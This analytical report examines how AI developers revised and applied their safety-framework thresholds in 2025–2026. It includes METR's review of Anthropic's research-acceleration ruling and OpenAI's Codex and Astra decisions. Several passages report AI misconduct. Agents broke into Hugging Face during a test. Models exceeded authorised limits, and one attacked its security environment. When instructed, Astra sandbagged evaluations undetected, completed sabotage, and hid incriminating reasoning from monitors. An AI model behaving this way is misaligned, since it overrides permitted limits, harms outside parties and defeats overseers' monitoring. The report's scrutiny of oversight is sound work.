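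Nevertheless, in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is evidence against reading the February rewrite as a sign that Anthropic would never stop for safety's sake. But outsiders could not have predicted from the policy when the pause would come, and nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition covers a very wide range of cases, but whether it has been met depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

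### Clarifications that moved the line

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, "compress two years of progress into one" could mean either that AI doubles the productivity of researchers or that it doubles the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic chose the second meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026. On its policy page, it described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. It described the revision slightly differently in the policy's changelog, as one that "involves some substantive changes" to match what it had intended.

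An example in version 3.4 helps to show why the choice makes a large difference. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Now suppose that AI tools double the pace of algorithmic research but do not produce any more chips. Algorithms become 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient, computing power still grows 3 times, and effective scale grows 27 times. This is only one and a half times the normal rate, because growth of 27 times is three factors of 3, while a normal year has two and the threshold requires four. To reach 81 with the same supply of chips, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic research.

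Anthropic narrowed the threshold again in version 3.4. It decided that the acceleration test would not be met if AI tools sped research up dramatically but something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. That is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that a chip shortage could keep the test from being met while AI takes over more and more of the research.

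Other parts of the wording became easier to meet. By version 3.4, Anthropic could also meet the threshold if its models were able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. For the acceleration test, Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, not observe it, and automation's role in the doubling only has to be plausible. These clauses had an effect in November 2026, when Anthropic ruled that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

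So Anthropic did not word this threshold so that it could never be crossed. It is harder to say whether the revisions delayed the crossing. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was therefore adjusting the definition when its models were, at the least, close to meeting it. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. The duties to delay, and the rule requiring outside review when Anthropic has heavily redacted a Risk Report, apply only to highly capable models, so narrowing the definition can postpone all of them.

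Anthropic lowered the harm required by its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons but raised the skill required of the model. In version 3.0, the threshold applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic also defined the comparison more carefully, as the difference between what a team could do with the model and what it could have done with the best AI available in 2023. The bar therefore does not rise as everybody's models improve.

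### The security footnote of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic changed only what its thresholds required. Certain thresholds require its "ASL-3" security standard, a set of protections against model theft. Under version 2.1 of its policy, the standard did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so it narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

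Anthropic gave specific reasons. For biological weapons, it worried about many people getting access to a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a technique for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It also thought few employees would be able to steal a model. For automated research, it was mainly concerned with sabotage by the AI itself. An expert could dispute these reasons, for example by pointing out that a thief could also give many people access by posting the stolen model online. But even good reasons do not explain why Anthropic reached this conclusion in May 2025 and not a year earlier. It may have looked closely at the standard for the first time because the deadline was near, which is how organisations often discover that a rule is impractical.

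### The smaller changes

The table lists some of Anthropic's other revisions, taken from the changelog in version 3.4 and from Williams and Freund.

| Version | Change | What it altered | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full assessments after six months of accumulated improvements, up from three | Observability | Looser |
| 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing, and no longer to stricter safeguards | Consequence | Looser |
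| 2.0 | New threshold for models that significantly advance AI development | Coverage | Tighter |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Coverage | Tighter |
| 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Ruling | Looser |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Sabotage by AI systems becomes a category of its own | Coverage | Tighter |
| 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations disappear | Coverage | Looser |
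| 3.2 (April 2026) | A trust separate from management can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Ruling, indirectly | Tighter |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff | Observability | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Observability | Tighter |

Anthropic has tightened a fair number of its commitments, and most of the recent tightening concerns what it will tell outsiders or let them examine. Most of its changes to what it must do once a threshold is crossed have loosened those requirements.

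The longer assessment interval shows that a revision can be hard to judge from its text alone. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late. It then doubled the interval, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. Anthropic reported the lapse itself, and the delay was trivial. It also admitted in the same note that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, a problem that more time would plausibly help with. These details make it less likely that the company changed the interval simply because it had missed a deadline.

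Anthropic's removal of cyber operations is harder to explain. It had never made them a formal threshold, but it had promised to keep assessing them. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought cyber operations were likely to cause a catastrophe. Seven months later, OpenAI ruled that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold in the same field.

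Anthropic's record of its policy changes is good but incomplete. Its policy page listed marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which changed the most. The page's summary of version 2.1 mentioned the new thresholds but not the promise Anthropic had dropped. Anthropic mentioned dropping it only in the changelog inside the policy.

### Is an honest retreat better than a doubtful promise?

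Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind its rivals; kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that any additional risk was small; or dropped it and said why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow in practice.

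This argument holds only if Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but nobody had tested the promise when Anthropic withdrew it, and the November pause suggests that the company can hold back more than they expected. Even a doubtful promise has some value because, as they acknowledge, deploying a model in breach of the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk will not provoke the same reaction.

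Anthropic could have been candid about the pause and still promised more. Williams and Freund suggest unconditional commitments it could have made with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a sufficiently capable model. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Finally, they worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could copy the retreat without publishing similar reports.

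### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original, from December 2023, sorted models into four levels of risk, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards applied. The revision kept two thresholds, High and Critical, and made deployment depend on whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which gave OpenAI more discretion over whether to deploy a model. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category, but it added detail elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score for identifying risks, and praised it for distinguishing several risks from autonomous models, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

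The same revision added a clause under which OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause is better than Anthropic's old footnote because outsiders would at least know from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had used it. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. In August 2026 the company announced another rewrite of its safety rules. The ruling on Astra came a month later, so the obvious check is to compare the definition of "Critical" before and after the rewrite.

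Google DeepMind's revisions help explain why its research threshold, read literally, is met only after a model has sped up AI progress. In February 2025, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed "can" and the number, so the threshold is met later and it is harder to tell what counts as a substantial acceleration. Yet in the same revision the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. The February version also had a competitor clause, under which Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

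Meta made its threshold depend on its rivals' models. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with describing such scenarios in more detail than most, including an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. But once a rival has released a model that can carry out that attack, Meta's own model no longer uniquely enables it. The threshold can therefore become laxer without any change to the framework's wording.

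Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Each company could justify relaxing its standards by pointing to the last one that did, without breaking its own rules. A fixed baseline, like the 2023 models in Anthropic's biological threshold, avoids this problem.

### What the scores can and cannot detect

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher proposed each score from 0 to 100%, and two others checked it for consistency. Promises that a company "may" do something earned less than firm ones. Anthropic came first with 34% for version 2.2 of its framework, which predates the rewrite, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta had 21% and Google DeepMind 20%,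 and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so even the leaders could improve a great deal by adopting what other companies already do.

The study found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat when companies provide neither a changelog nor reasons. If a company stated a limit on acceptable risk, readers could see when the company raised it, but every company scored below 25% on defining one.

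These scores are a poor guide to whether a model would trigger a threshold. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, they measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is, so a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also don't reflect whether companies keep their commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

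The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index partly fills this gap. Stelling and colleagues describe its 33 indicators as extending beyond the frameworks to other safety practices. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while the SaferAI study puts Meta slightly ahead because Meta's written commitments are more explicit. If a company does well in one ranking and badly in the other, its written commitments may be stronger or weaker than its actual practices.

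### Telling learning from evasion

A revised threshold is almost no evidence that the developer gamed it. Honest developers also revise their thresholds, because the first attempts were crude and the technology changed quickly. Suppose that 20% of developers are evasive, and that within two years 95% of evasive developers and 90% of honest ones revise a threshold. A revision then raises the chance that a developer is evasive from 20% to only 21%. Now suppose that the developer loosened a threshold within weeks of a model coming close to it, which 60% of evasive developers and 15% of honest ones would do. The chance then rises from 20% to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why the circumstances of a revision matter much more than the revision itself.

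The timing of xAI's revision looks worse than that of Anthropic's. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, released in August, did not contain these thresholds. Although a draft is not yet a commitment and xAI may have had other reasons for dropping them, the timing is very suspicious.

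Another test is whether the developer's reason explains the change it made. Ambiguity is a good reason for Anthropic to reword a threshold, but a poor reason to require a positive finding where doubt used to be enough, because the company then benefits from ambiguity. The argument about competitors explains why Anthropic dropped the pause, but not why it dropped the affirmative case. The affirmative case required Anthropic to write and defend an argument, which would not by itself have forced it to stop, although it would have faced a harder choice if it could not have written a convincing one.

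In November, Anthropic ruled that it had met the new threshold. This is evidence against evasion, but weaker than it first appears, because the company had by then reduced the consequences of meeting it. Under version 2.2, the affirmative case would very probably have been due earlier, since models that double the pace of AI research, or soon will, can presumably do the work of a junior researcher.

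Internal records would show more about a revision than any comparison of the old and new texts. An auditor could check whether staff proposed the revision before or after they saw test results for the model it affected, and whether anyone estimated how the new wording would change the ruling on that model. Outsiders could learn nearly as much if developers applied the old threshold alongside the new one for a year after each revision and published both rulings. If the rulings agreed, the revision would have changed little in practice. If a model crossed only the old threshold, the developer would have to explain why that no longer mattered.

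Anthropic already keeps a record of this sort for the safety goals in its Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, target date and outcome of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. The company has also said that it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them, but it has made no such promise about its thresholds.

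## What happened when a developer's own trigger came close or was reached?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made three decisions about their own thresholds that outsiders can follow in some detail. In February OpenAI decided that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards that critics thought were due. In September it decided that another model, Astra, had reached the highest level in its framework. In November Anthropic decided that AI was speeding up its progress enough to meet the threshold it had revised in July. In all three cases the company had written the threshold's wording itself and held most of the evidence.

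### A staff survey with one answer missing

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which nobody can measure directly. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6.

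METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative, a small error that matters more when few people respond. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before it could automate all of it. Even if a company is right that its models cannot replace its researchers, it could fail to notice that they have doubled the pace of research.

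METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly for reasons that Anthropic had not given. METR's own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of those areas since its release. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR advises readers to start with the original version.

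Even a good survey would measure only a distant proxy for the threshold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic had reported for its model Mythos. It describes the gain as very unlikely if the figure meant that staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

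Even a true fourfold gain would not double the overall rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. The pace of algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so four times the labour doubles it. But in Anthropic's own example, that pace has to triple for the overall rate to double, which takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra puts the real requirement at perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

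### "Less than a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the revised threshold. According to Zinner, the company said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR had access to the private version, which was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the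 result roughly two.

Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public statement was accurate, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was about as wide, in proportion, as the interval METR later calculated for a related measure (1.5 to 2.8), the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would reduce this somewhat. Anthropic could hardly have ruled that the threshold was unmet under the policy's older rule on doubt, but it could under the newer one.

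Anthropic had a better argument about the cause of the 2025 speedup. The threshold requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of any doubling, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speedup. However, it also believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace, and the word "plausibly" makes the threshold easier to meet.

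METR thought that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at that date. METR described the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it would not have implied that disaster was near. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

### What METR measured and what it could not publish

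From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR's only payment was free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, headcount and AI use, but they did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

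Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report these figures from METR's assessment:

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
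|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Overall figures that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumptions behind the analysis, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the result could be barely above Anthropic's old pace or far beyond the threshold, depending on a technical choice with no obviously right answer. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other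 developers do.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, while METR used a comparison period that may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic. A slow stretch would make the later increase look larger, so the figure the policy calls for may be lower than 1.9, unless AI was already helping noticeably in the earlier period.

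METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was subjective. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, although it is close to the tenfold gain in Cotra's model.

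Readers cannot check much of this. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

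The reason is credible, since describing what speeds up research could help a rival do the same. METR had also negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have thought the benchmark index was the whole case. METR's earlier work for Anthropic was done under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review but removed nothing. However, they had worked only from the internal report, so they had much less to reveal.

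The unreleased models greatly changed the evidence on how fast AI was progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

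### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a prospectus, a document that describes the company and its risks to investors. It changed the passage about its research threshold twice in fifteen days, and Zinner compared the versions.

On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold and removed the sentence about current models. It based this determination on its expectations of future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything it had "observed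 from current models".

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that the model was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, which is the other way to meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both documents can be right, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's progress across models. Still, someone who read only the card would have got the wrong idea of the company's progress.

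Anthropic could rule as it did because the threshold requires it only to "observe or expect" a doubling. Including "expect" is sensible because benchmark results come late. No one can measure a model until the research behind it is finished. If the threshold required an observed doubling, as Google DeepMind's does when read literally, Anthropic would have had to wait until the acceleration was well under way. By its own account, it had already missed one acceleration while it was happening.

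The quoted wording doesn't specify how soon Anthropic must expect the doubling, or how confident it must be. A company that expects a doubling within three months and one that expects it within three years would both qualify. Anthropic could have read the wording loosely and declared the threshold met in August, when its central estimate was just below two and its models were still improving, or read it strictly and waited past November. The wording allowed the threshold to trip early but left Anthropic a good deal of freedom over when.

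Outsiders also have less to examine in the November ruling. METR could inspect the data on acceleration that had already occurred, but the November ruling rests on forecasts, some of which Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment days earlier. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

The ruling came five days after METR published its assessment. METR may have influenced Anthropic, or both may have been responding to the same data. The announcement appeared in a prospectus, which may also matter because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one. When Zinner looked, Anthropic had not announced the ruling in its newsroom or on its policy page, where people who follow its safety commitments would look.

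### What Anthropic owed after its ruling

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down because it has met this threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic instead plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for insider threats, including from its own models, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests meant to find more ways around its safeguards than all participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. Its Risk Reports are to describe progress, subject to external review.

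These plans address the danger fairly directly. Anthropic warned investors that, as AI does more of its work, the company may lose sight of processes that people can then no longer understand or control. A complete record of development would help with that, but the more demanding measures are still only recommendations for the whole industry. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

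The difference between the prospectus and the system card could matter in practice, because Anthropic's remaining duties to delay development apply only if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold but holds that its newest released model has not. On one reading, those duties do not apply until a particular model crosses it, so the ruling would have changed little.

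### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The threshold was triggered in the normal way, but there was a dispute about what OpenAI then had to do.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release, and accused the company of violating California's AI safety law.

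OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so on its reading the framework did not require the extra safeguards.

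There is a reasonable case for such a condition. A model that can write an exploit but loses track of its task after an hour is dangerous if a criminal uses it, but much less likely to carry out a long campaign on its own. A company might well want different safeguards for the two risks.

Critics reply that OpenAI could not show that the condition was unmet. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the company had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. It also notes that OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Without a good measurement, the ruling depended on which side had the burden of proof. Suppose that OpenAI put the chance that the model had long-range autonomy at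 30%. It could release the model without the safeguards if they were required only when it found autonomy, but not if they were required unless it could rule autonomy out.

The timing counts against OpenAI too. It published its clarification together with the first model that the clarification exempted. Even if it had always meant the framework to be read this way, nobody outside the company could have confirmed that beforehand. If OpenAI had settled on the condition earlier, it could have written the condition into the framework and said how it would test for autonomy.

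The argument continued after OpenAI's ruling. In July, after some of OpenAI's models had acted outside their authorised limits, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red lines, and they brought up the same safeguards again.

### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI treated doubt very differently six months after the Codex release. Under its framework, a model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

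OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had such capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

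The slowdown had another cause besides the threshold. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. Because of the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest training run for longer, until 28 August. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but the incident had just shown what a less capable model could do, and it is hard to know how strictly OpenAI would have applied its threshold otherwise.

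On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical level, which it had previously been unable to rule out. The evidence was strong, though Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it first appeared. ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine into attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

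The most relevant evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools. They supervised it only for safety and to validate its results, and were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and could run commands on the computer, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

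Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A team that wanted to avoid the Critical label could reasonably have cited Irregular's results and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and that Astra had not produced exploits "of all severity levels" in each. OpenAI still decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That reading seems right, because a model that can break a current browser without human ideas has the ability the threshold is meant to catch. But the wording did not require this conclusion, just as the wording in February had not required the opposite one.

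### The second ruling on Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. The designation allowed release but required OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also decided whether its safeguards met that requirement.

OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. It encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated the systems that ran it and required alignment tests before staff could use a new version. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. During internal training and tests, OpenAI pages staff if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes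 that the alarm is false, so doubt again counts towards stopping. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. In this test, the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes recognise tests.

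OpenAI prominently disclosed another weakness in the safeguards. Its monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had seen this mainly when the model was instructed to do it, and other tests suggested that Astra was better behaved overall. Still, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient even though it found that the model could get past one of them.

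Outsiders can therefore give OpenAI considerable credit for the first ruling, which delayed the model by some weeks, without knowing whether the second was sound. The second ruling decided whether the public got the model at all, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

Numbers would not necessarily have helped, because if a developer chooses both the test and the cut-off, a precise result can depend on as much judgement as a vague one. In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach the Critical level because it missed the numerical cut-off on all four tests. On one, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. The other three tests were new. OpenAI says it had been working on new tests before it began evaluating Astra. It set the three provisional cut-offs after internal discussion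 and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult.

### How the companies counted doubt

All three cases involved serious uncertainty, and the companies resolved it in different directions. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards, but in August it applied them to Astra partly because it did not know whether that model was Critical. Anthropic thought in August that it might have exceeded a factor of two, but ruled that it had not. In November, it ruled that the threshold was met, although METR's estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Better measurement would have narrowed these disputes, but each ruling also depended on the company's judgment.

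Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that they will sometimes declare their own thresholds met, but they did so when the consequences were bearable. Anthropic could keep developing models afterwards, and OpenAI could release Astra once it was satisfied with its safeguards. Neither case shows how a company would decide if it then had to withdraw a profitable model permanently.

These cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often developers rule against themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the two thresholds they declared met, and critics found the Codex dispute because OpenAI had described its reasoning in a public document. If a company decides that a threshold is unmet and publishes little about why, outsiders may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

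## Why are defeaters of alignment claims hard to observe?

OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a hardened browser by giving it the task and waiting 41 hours. A model that breaks in has shown the ability, whatever its aims. No developer can settle an alignment claim this way, because a model that behaves well for 41 hours may have no hidden aim, or may have one but no good occasion to act on it.

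### Claims about untested situations

A developer who claims a model has no hidden aims is predicting its behaviour in every situation it will meet, most of which nobody has tested. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the invented coding model's work sessions, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident the model misbehaves in fewer than about one session in 1,000. If engineers run a million sessions a year, up to about 1,000 could still include misbehaviour. This estimate holds only if the reviewers would recognise misbehaviour and next year's work resembles this year's.

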